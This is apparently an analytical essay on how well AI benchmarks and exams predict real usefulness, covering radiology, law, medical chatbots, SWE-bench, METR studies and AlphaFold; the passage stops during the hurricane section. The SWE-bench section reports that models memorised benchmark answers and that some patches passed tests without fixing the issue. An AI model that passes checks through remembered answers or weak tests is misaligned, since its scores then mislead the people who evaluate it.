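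Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, September 2025) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. But most models detect a single problem in a single type of scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. A hospital would need dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's day.

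Models often do worse on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data, where the equipment or imaging methods may differ. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. A model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 70% would make three times as many mistakes. Developers often don't check for this. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Test collections also tend to leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, which makes them easier than ordinary work. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

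A model that does well alone may still fail to help the person using it, as an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms showed. The FDA approved such software in 1998 after good results in trials. From 2001, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, the clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

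Part of the problem was probably that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without it found 68%. The gap was widest when the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that doctors were reassured when it marked nothing. A test of the software alone could not have shown this. Wide use isn't proof of usefulness either, since here the government was paying doctors to use a product that didn't help.

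Even for human radiologists, test results can be a poor predictor of clinical performance. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard set of images and their accuracy with real patients. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it had so few readers and they may all have been similarly good, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

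The FDA lets a company sell software that assists a doctor if it performs as well as similar products already on the market. Software that works without a doctor has to meet a much higher standard, and must be able to reject any image it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, one of the few products to qualify, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Clinics can use it only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and it rejects poor photographs. Many malpractice insurers also refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, so IDx-DR's maker insures clinics itself. These obstacles aren't evidence that models read scans badly, although the FDA has good reason to be cautious while models remain unreliable at new hospitals.

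As a result, use has grown much more slowly than the number of products. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had started trying or using it reported a high degree of success.

Meanwhile demand for radiologists has risen. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, although inflation accounts for roughly three-quarters of that rise. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images, so software that interpreted every image would still have left most of the job. Interpretation probably takes up a larger share of the time of the many radiologists who now work from home and rarely speak to a patient.

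Faster reading can also increase the number of scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, and between 2000 and 2008 the amount of imaging per insured American rose by 60%.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Some hospital executives now agree with him. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie, a news site for the radiology profession, quotes him in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* but disagrees.

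David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, made a narrower claim. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying that AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients "who have an essentially negative scan". Taken literally, this figure is unhelpful, because software that called every scan normal would be right about all of those patients. He may have meant that when the software calls a low-risk scan normal, it is almost always correct. That would be much more useful, but it still needs to be compared with the accuracy of calling every scan normal, which would be 99.5% if five patients in 1,000 had the disease.

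The best evidence that newer software can help comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to a system in which AI first estimated the risk of cancer. Two radiologists then read each of the highest-risk mammograms and one read each of the others, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The new system found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The researchers tested the software and the doctors together, on ordinary patients.

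## What has passing exams for lawyers and doctors shown?

Law and medicine come closest to using exams the way some definitions of AGI do, because passing helps decide whether a person may practise. Language models have now passed exams in both fields. The results have been good evidence of what the models know, but they have not reliably predicted how much people gain from using the models.

### How GPT-4 reached the top 10%

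When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. OpenAI reported a score of 298. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297, far above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

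Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of the top 10% figure. The exam's makers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The best lead was a footnote that mentioned a chart from a recent sitting, in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

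| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | near 90th percentile | – | – |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the whole exam in the bottom row. GPT-4's answers are the same throughout the table, but its rank falls when people who failed are left out. GPT-4 scored higher than 62 of every 100 first-time test-takers, including everyone who failed. If 30 of the 100 failed, leaving them out means GPT-4 beat 32 of the remaining 70, or 46%.

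VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. His last two rows are also estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. But February's test-takers are clearly the least suitable comparison, and the bottom row is the relevant one for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. Martínez also questioned how the written answers had been marked, though he reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158. With that score, GPT-4 needed only 115 of the 200 points for written work to pass in Arizona. It reportedly got 140, so it seems to have passed comfortably.

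Today's models would very likely rank far higher in every row. The comparison group still matters for any definition of AGI that sets a percentile, such as the Metaculus checklist's 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, because the score a machine needs depends on who else takes the test.

### Invented cases in court

Martínez had a more basic doubt about whether the bar exam is a good test of legal work, for people or machines. It covers general principles, not the law of any particular state, and it includes multiple-choice questions, which aren't part of a lawyer's normal work. Candidates write a practical document in one part of the exam, but they receive all the legal materials they need, so they don't have to find real precedents.

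Many people have got into trouble by relying on chatbots to find precedents. In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's launch, a federal court in New York ruled on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, lists ten fabricated precedents in the case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. It held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that blogs about legal AI.

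People without a lawyer account for many of these decisions, but the number of American decisions involving lawyers has also grown quickly. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI.

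Legal research tools that look up real documents before they answer should make fewer errors, but they still produced false information at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions have probably improved, although courts still named specialised legal products as the source of invented cases in orders from April 2026.

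Nobody can calculate an error rate from these court records, because the number of documents lawyers prepare with AI is unknown. The count also rises when more people use AI or when judges check citations more carefully, and the records leave out everything that went well. They do establish that qualified lawyers often fail to check a model's work, even when a search for the case name would expose the mistake. To find out whether a model helps overall, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, as several teams have done in medicine.

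### When members of the public asked for medical advice

Language models now get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%, so these exams no longer distinguish between the best models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people who need this medical knowledge can get it from the models. Andrew Bean, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also led the review of 445 benchmarks that found little evidence of construct validity.

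The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

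The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage, averaged over the three models.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
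| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant | 69% |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using the models, which implies that the control group succeeded in somewhat under half of cases. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, and the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

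The drop from 94.9% to 69% happened largely because the models didn't get the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

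The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

A model with more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix this. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. If that ratio held, people using a model that always mentioned a relevant condition would still name one only about 50% of the time, roughly as often as the control group.

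The models' scores on exam questions did not reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues collected 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while the people using it scored below 20%. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the two scores were largely unrelated. The researchers also had another language model play the patient in place of the participants, which looks like a much more realistic test. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

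The study's limits probably make chatbots look worse than they are. The participants weren't ill, and they were paid £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a script provides and has more reason to keep asking questions. Patients also don't need to name their condition if they take the right action, and chatbot users chose the right action about as often as the other participants. The three models tested are also now old.

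### The same model in Nairobi's clinics

GPT-4o did much better in a study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red warning for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

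Penda randomly gave the tool to half its clinical officers, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The paper's other figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it.

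Some of that improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because a tool that prompts clinicians for missing details makes notes look better. The reviewing doctors agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped write it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

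*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a larger randomised trial of the effect on patients' health. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers in Penda's clinics, and again used GPT-4o. Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients those officers saw, compared with 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

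This result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and a tool would have to be remarkably good to achieve that when so few treatments fail. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

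The Oxford and Nairobi studies both included GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain why only one group of users gained. The clinical officers had examined the patient, knew which details mattered and could judge the advice. But medical training isn't enough by itself. Bean and colleagues cite *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), as evidence that giving physicians a language model doesn't improve their clinical reasoning.

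The way Penda built the tool into the visit probably mattered as well. Officers had to click a button to get advice from the first version, and used it in only about 60% of visits. The version in the study ran automatically, so officers didn't have to decide when to ask or what to type, but they still ignored many of the red warnings in the first month. Penda kept the same model but made the tool faster, coached the officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%.

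Agweyu and colleagues' trial had no such incentives. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of those cases.

### Systems that ask the questions

Developers can also try to fix the first failure in the Oxford study, people leaving out important symptoms, by having the model interview them as a doctor would. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot with different instructions. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final diagnosis, and were on average about 28% more accurate.

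The researchers, who work at Google, counted an answer as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one that a participant later reported from a clinician. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. This measures how good the chatbot's list was, so the study offers a convincing remedy for missing information but doesn't test whether people can pick the right diagnosis from a list.

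In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) left that choice to a doctor. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients talked to a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro up to five days before an appointment, and their doctor received the conversation and a summary. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent evaluators rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value for money.

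The 90% figure may be slightly too high, because the doctors had seen the system's list before making their own diagnosis. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the system made patients better off. It also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangerous mistakes.

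These studies all used models from 2024 or 2025, though several were published in 2026. Current models are much stronger and would almost certainly give better answers. They may also be better at getting people to describe their symptoms and at explaining what to do, but a higher exam score isn't evidence of either.

### What a pass is evidence for

Licensing exam questions include a complete description of the case. A model that passes very likely has the knowledge to answer well when someone gives it a similar description outside the exam, as the 94.9% in the Oxford study suggests. This can hold for real patients too. R&D World describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 worked from the records of people arriving at an emergency department. It gave an exact or close diagnosis 67% of the time, more often than two physicians with the same information, though hospital staff had collected that information.

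Whether the patient benefits depends on several steps, and the exam tests only one of them. Suppose the model gets the information it needs in 70% of cases, gives the right answer in 90% of those, and the user acts on a right answer half the time. The model then leads the user to do the right thing in about 32% of cases (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase this to only 35%, while raising the share of users who act on a right answer to 80% would increase it to 50%. Even the right action may not change the outcome, since many patients recover anyway and some don't respond to treatment.

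An exam-based definition of AGI has the same gap. A machine could beat all three graduate students in the Metaculus parity exam without anyone having tried to use its answers.

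## Do coding benchmarks predict useful software work?

Coding benchmarks have an advantage over medical exams because they can use real pieces of work and a computer can check the results. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from the records of real software projects. By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of them. Models had become much better at programming, but the scores greatly overstated how much of a programmer's work the models could do.

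### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each problem starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with an open-source project. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before anyone resolved it, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Grading software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group failed before the original programmer resolved the issue and should now pass. The second group passed all along and should still pass, to confirm that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

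Researchers had released a larger set, SWE-bench, in 2023, but some of its problems were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) considered the benchmark far more realistic than earlier coding benchmarks, which mostly set self-contained puzzles. It was also narrow. All the problems came from 12 Python projects, and nearly half came from one of them, the web framework Django. Engineers estimated that someone who knew the code could fix about 90% of the problems in under an hour, and that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. The reviewers had also removed unclear issues, so a model rarely had to work out what someone wanted.

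Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model could fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects by itself. Any definition of AGI requires much more than that, and later findings weakened their claim.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

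OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

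The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had found difficult. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a definition of AGI that required 90% would have favoured models that remembered the answers.

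Models had memorized some of the benchmark's problems and fixes. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced a setting with that name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and the human fix from only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes in detail.

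This establishes that all three models had seen some of the answers in training, quite possibly by accident, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI went further and wrote that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real-world ability. The evidence for that is weaker, because a model can remember a few answers and also be a better programmer than its predecessor. The two faults also have opposite effects on the score, since bad tests lower it by rejecting correct work and remembered answers raise it.

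### The successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The leading models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

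If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in about 9% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement.

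Broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, even if the models went from failing all of them to passing all of them. At least 27 points must have come from sound tasks, although some of that gain may reflect practice on similar problems and not carry over to other work.

### What maintainers would accept

The people who maintain real software projects expect a patch to do more than pass the tests. To change an open-source project, a programmer submits a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge the patches models had written for SWE-bench Verified.

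METR recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

Maintainers can reasonably disagree about a patch, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' merge rates by this human baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' automatic scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

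The gap is real, but the 24-point figure is less precise than it looks. With a sample of only 47 patches, the true human baseline could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. METR's averages imply a raw merge rate of about 23% and an automatic score of about 58%, so across that range of baselines the adjusted gap could be as small as 16 points or as large as 30.

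The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and some passed every test without fixing the issue. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly by writing better code.

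METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a person would normally revise the patch after comments from the maintainer. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections, so the study doesn't show a limit on what the models could do. METR did make acceptance easier in one respect by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which projects usually expect contributors to write.

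### Slower, and convinced they were faster

A patch that a maintainer would reject may still save time if a programmer can quickly repair it. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saved time in practice. They ran the trial between February and June 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

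The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude models in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

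The developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, so AI couldn't appear to help by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. But the study covered a small group working on code they knew very well, for projects with strict standards. AI would probably have helped newcomers more. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings. Their finding about perception may matter more widely, because it casts doubt on any survey that asks programmers whether AI makes them faster.

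METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero change.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Other developers found it hard to record their hours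 because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The change is more believable because ten people from the first trial returned, and the estimate for them moved from AI clearly slowing them down to probably speeding them up in about half a year.

### More code and slightly more software

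Researchers can avoid the problem of unwilling volunteers by studying companies' records. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed data from about 700 firms that use Jellyfish's software to track their engineers' work. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare those that had adopted a tool with those that hadn't yet. This method assumes that both groups would have changed in similar ways if neither had adopted a tool.

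They measured how much code was written and how much work was finished, counting work as finished when engineers marked it as resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. Their August 2026 paper covers the period up to March. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the results of a November update with data up to August.

| Effect of adopting AI agents | August version | November version |
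|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Items of work finished | No significant change; 12% at most | +14%, borderline |

The firms wrote much more code but finished only slightly more work. The November version's estimate for finished work is above the August version's plausible range. The set of firms changed between versions, so the increase may not be a real trend. Even so, it would be a mistake to keep citing the August result as proof that AI agents add nothing to output.

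The study *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools together increased the number of saved changes to code by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

Much of the extra code was waiting for review. In Chen and Stratton's November data, the time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56%, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each change. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time, and planning, review and release take the rest. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the project takes about 73% as long, and a team can finish 36% more projects in a year. Even if the writing took no time, the team could finish only 67% more.

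The evidence about quality is mixed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual productivity. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and their result is more convincing because they compared against firms that hadn't yet adopted the tools. But Woodruff points out that bug reports can miss serious failures, and that firms that pay to monitor their engineering may be more careful than most.

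Measures of code output can also become targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a company that told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. An engineer can do that by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

### Wrong about direction, or only about size?

Programmers have found the tools worth using. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, and agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, longer than almost any task in SWE-bench Verified. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, as saying that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that checking, review and security now do. Scientific American cites a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which 90% used AI at work and over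 80% said it made them more productive.

METR's first trial is a reason to treat the 80% figure with caution. But wide use is better evidence of usefulness here than it was with the mammogram software, which American radiologists were paid extra to use. METR's developers even turned down paid work because they would have had to do some of it without AI.

The benchmark therefore broadly showed the direction of progress, and METR's merge study allows a rough estimate of how much it misstated the size. METR calculated a *time horizon* for each model, which is the time a person would need to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

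| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are shaky, because most of the benchmark's problems take a similar time and METR had to extrapolate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes last or joint last. GPT-5 comes second by the tests but joint last by the judgment of the maintainers, who often disliked the quality of its code. The benchmark could easily have misled a buyer choosing between models of the same year, even though it correctly showed that models had improved since 2024.

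METR estimates the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about sevenfold. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, who worked on both the merge study and the first trial, argues that a gap of that size won't last long because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would close in about 8 to 17 months, so a forecaster who took the scores at face value would have been roughly a year too early. This assumes that AI's ability to produce work maintainers accept improves as fast as its ability to pass tests. METR found weak signs that it improves more slowly, but these largely disappeared when the analysis included only models that had led the field on release.

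The gap between code and finished software may last longer, because a better coding model shortens the queue for review only if it also writes code that is easier to approve or does some of the reviewing. In Chen and Stratton's model of a software firm, output rises by 58% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* researchers expect better AI to ease such bottlenecks. About 79% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's November data had already adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

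## When has climbing a benchmark produced real ability?

Developers trying to raise benchmark scores have produced abilities that people now rely on in at least three fields: predicting the shapes of proteins, forecasting hurricanes and proving theorems. The protein and hurricane tests were already very close to the work itself. Olympiad problems are less like mathematical research, but models settled decades-old research problems less than a year after winning olympiad gold medals.

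### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. In 1994 researchers started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to test how well computers could predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Entrants get only the sequence and must submit predictions before the shapes become public.

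To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the protein's real shape and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 85. Researchers regard a prediction that scores about 90 as roughly as good as an experimental result.

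For about a decade up to 2016, the best entrants typically scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 59 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all the proteins. AlphaFold could not have memorised the answers, because they had not been published. Luck could not have helped much either, because although a team could submit five predictions for each protein, the main ranking used only the one it had marked beforehand as its first choice.

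The predictions were useful immediately. One protein in the 2020 contest came from a German laboratory that had spent about ten years trying to interpret its X-ray data. The researchers used AlphaFold's prediction to solve the structure in half an hour. By 2022, DeepMind and a European research institute had put more than 200 million predicted structures online. Over two million people had used AlphaFold by the time two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

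A good score at CASP doesn't guarantee a new medicine. AlphaFold usually predicts a single fixed shape for a protein, but many proteins change shape as they work. A drug company still has to find a safe molecule and test it on patients.

### Hurricanes

Nobody can train a model on next week's storm. During each storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts its position and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead, and after the season it measures how far each forecast was from what happened. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, also calculate each forecast's skill, which is its percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

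skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline predicts a storm's path from only its recent movement and the typical behaviour of past storms, so forecasters get little credit for an easy season. In 2025 the Center's two-day forecasts for the Atlantic were wrong by 53.4 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, which implies that the baseline was wrong by about 191 nautical miles.

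Google DeepMind trains weather models directly on a measure of forecast error. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe one that produces many possible scenarios and learns to minimise this score:

average distance from the scenarios to the outcome − ½ × average distance between scenarios

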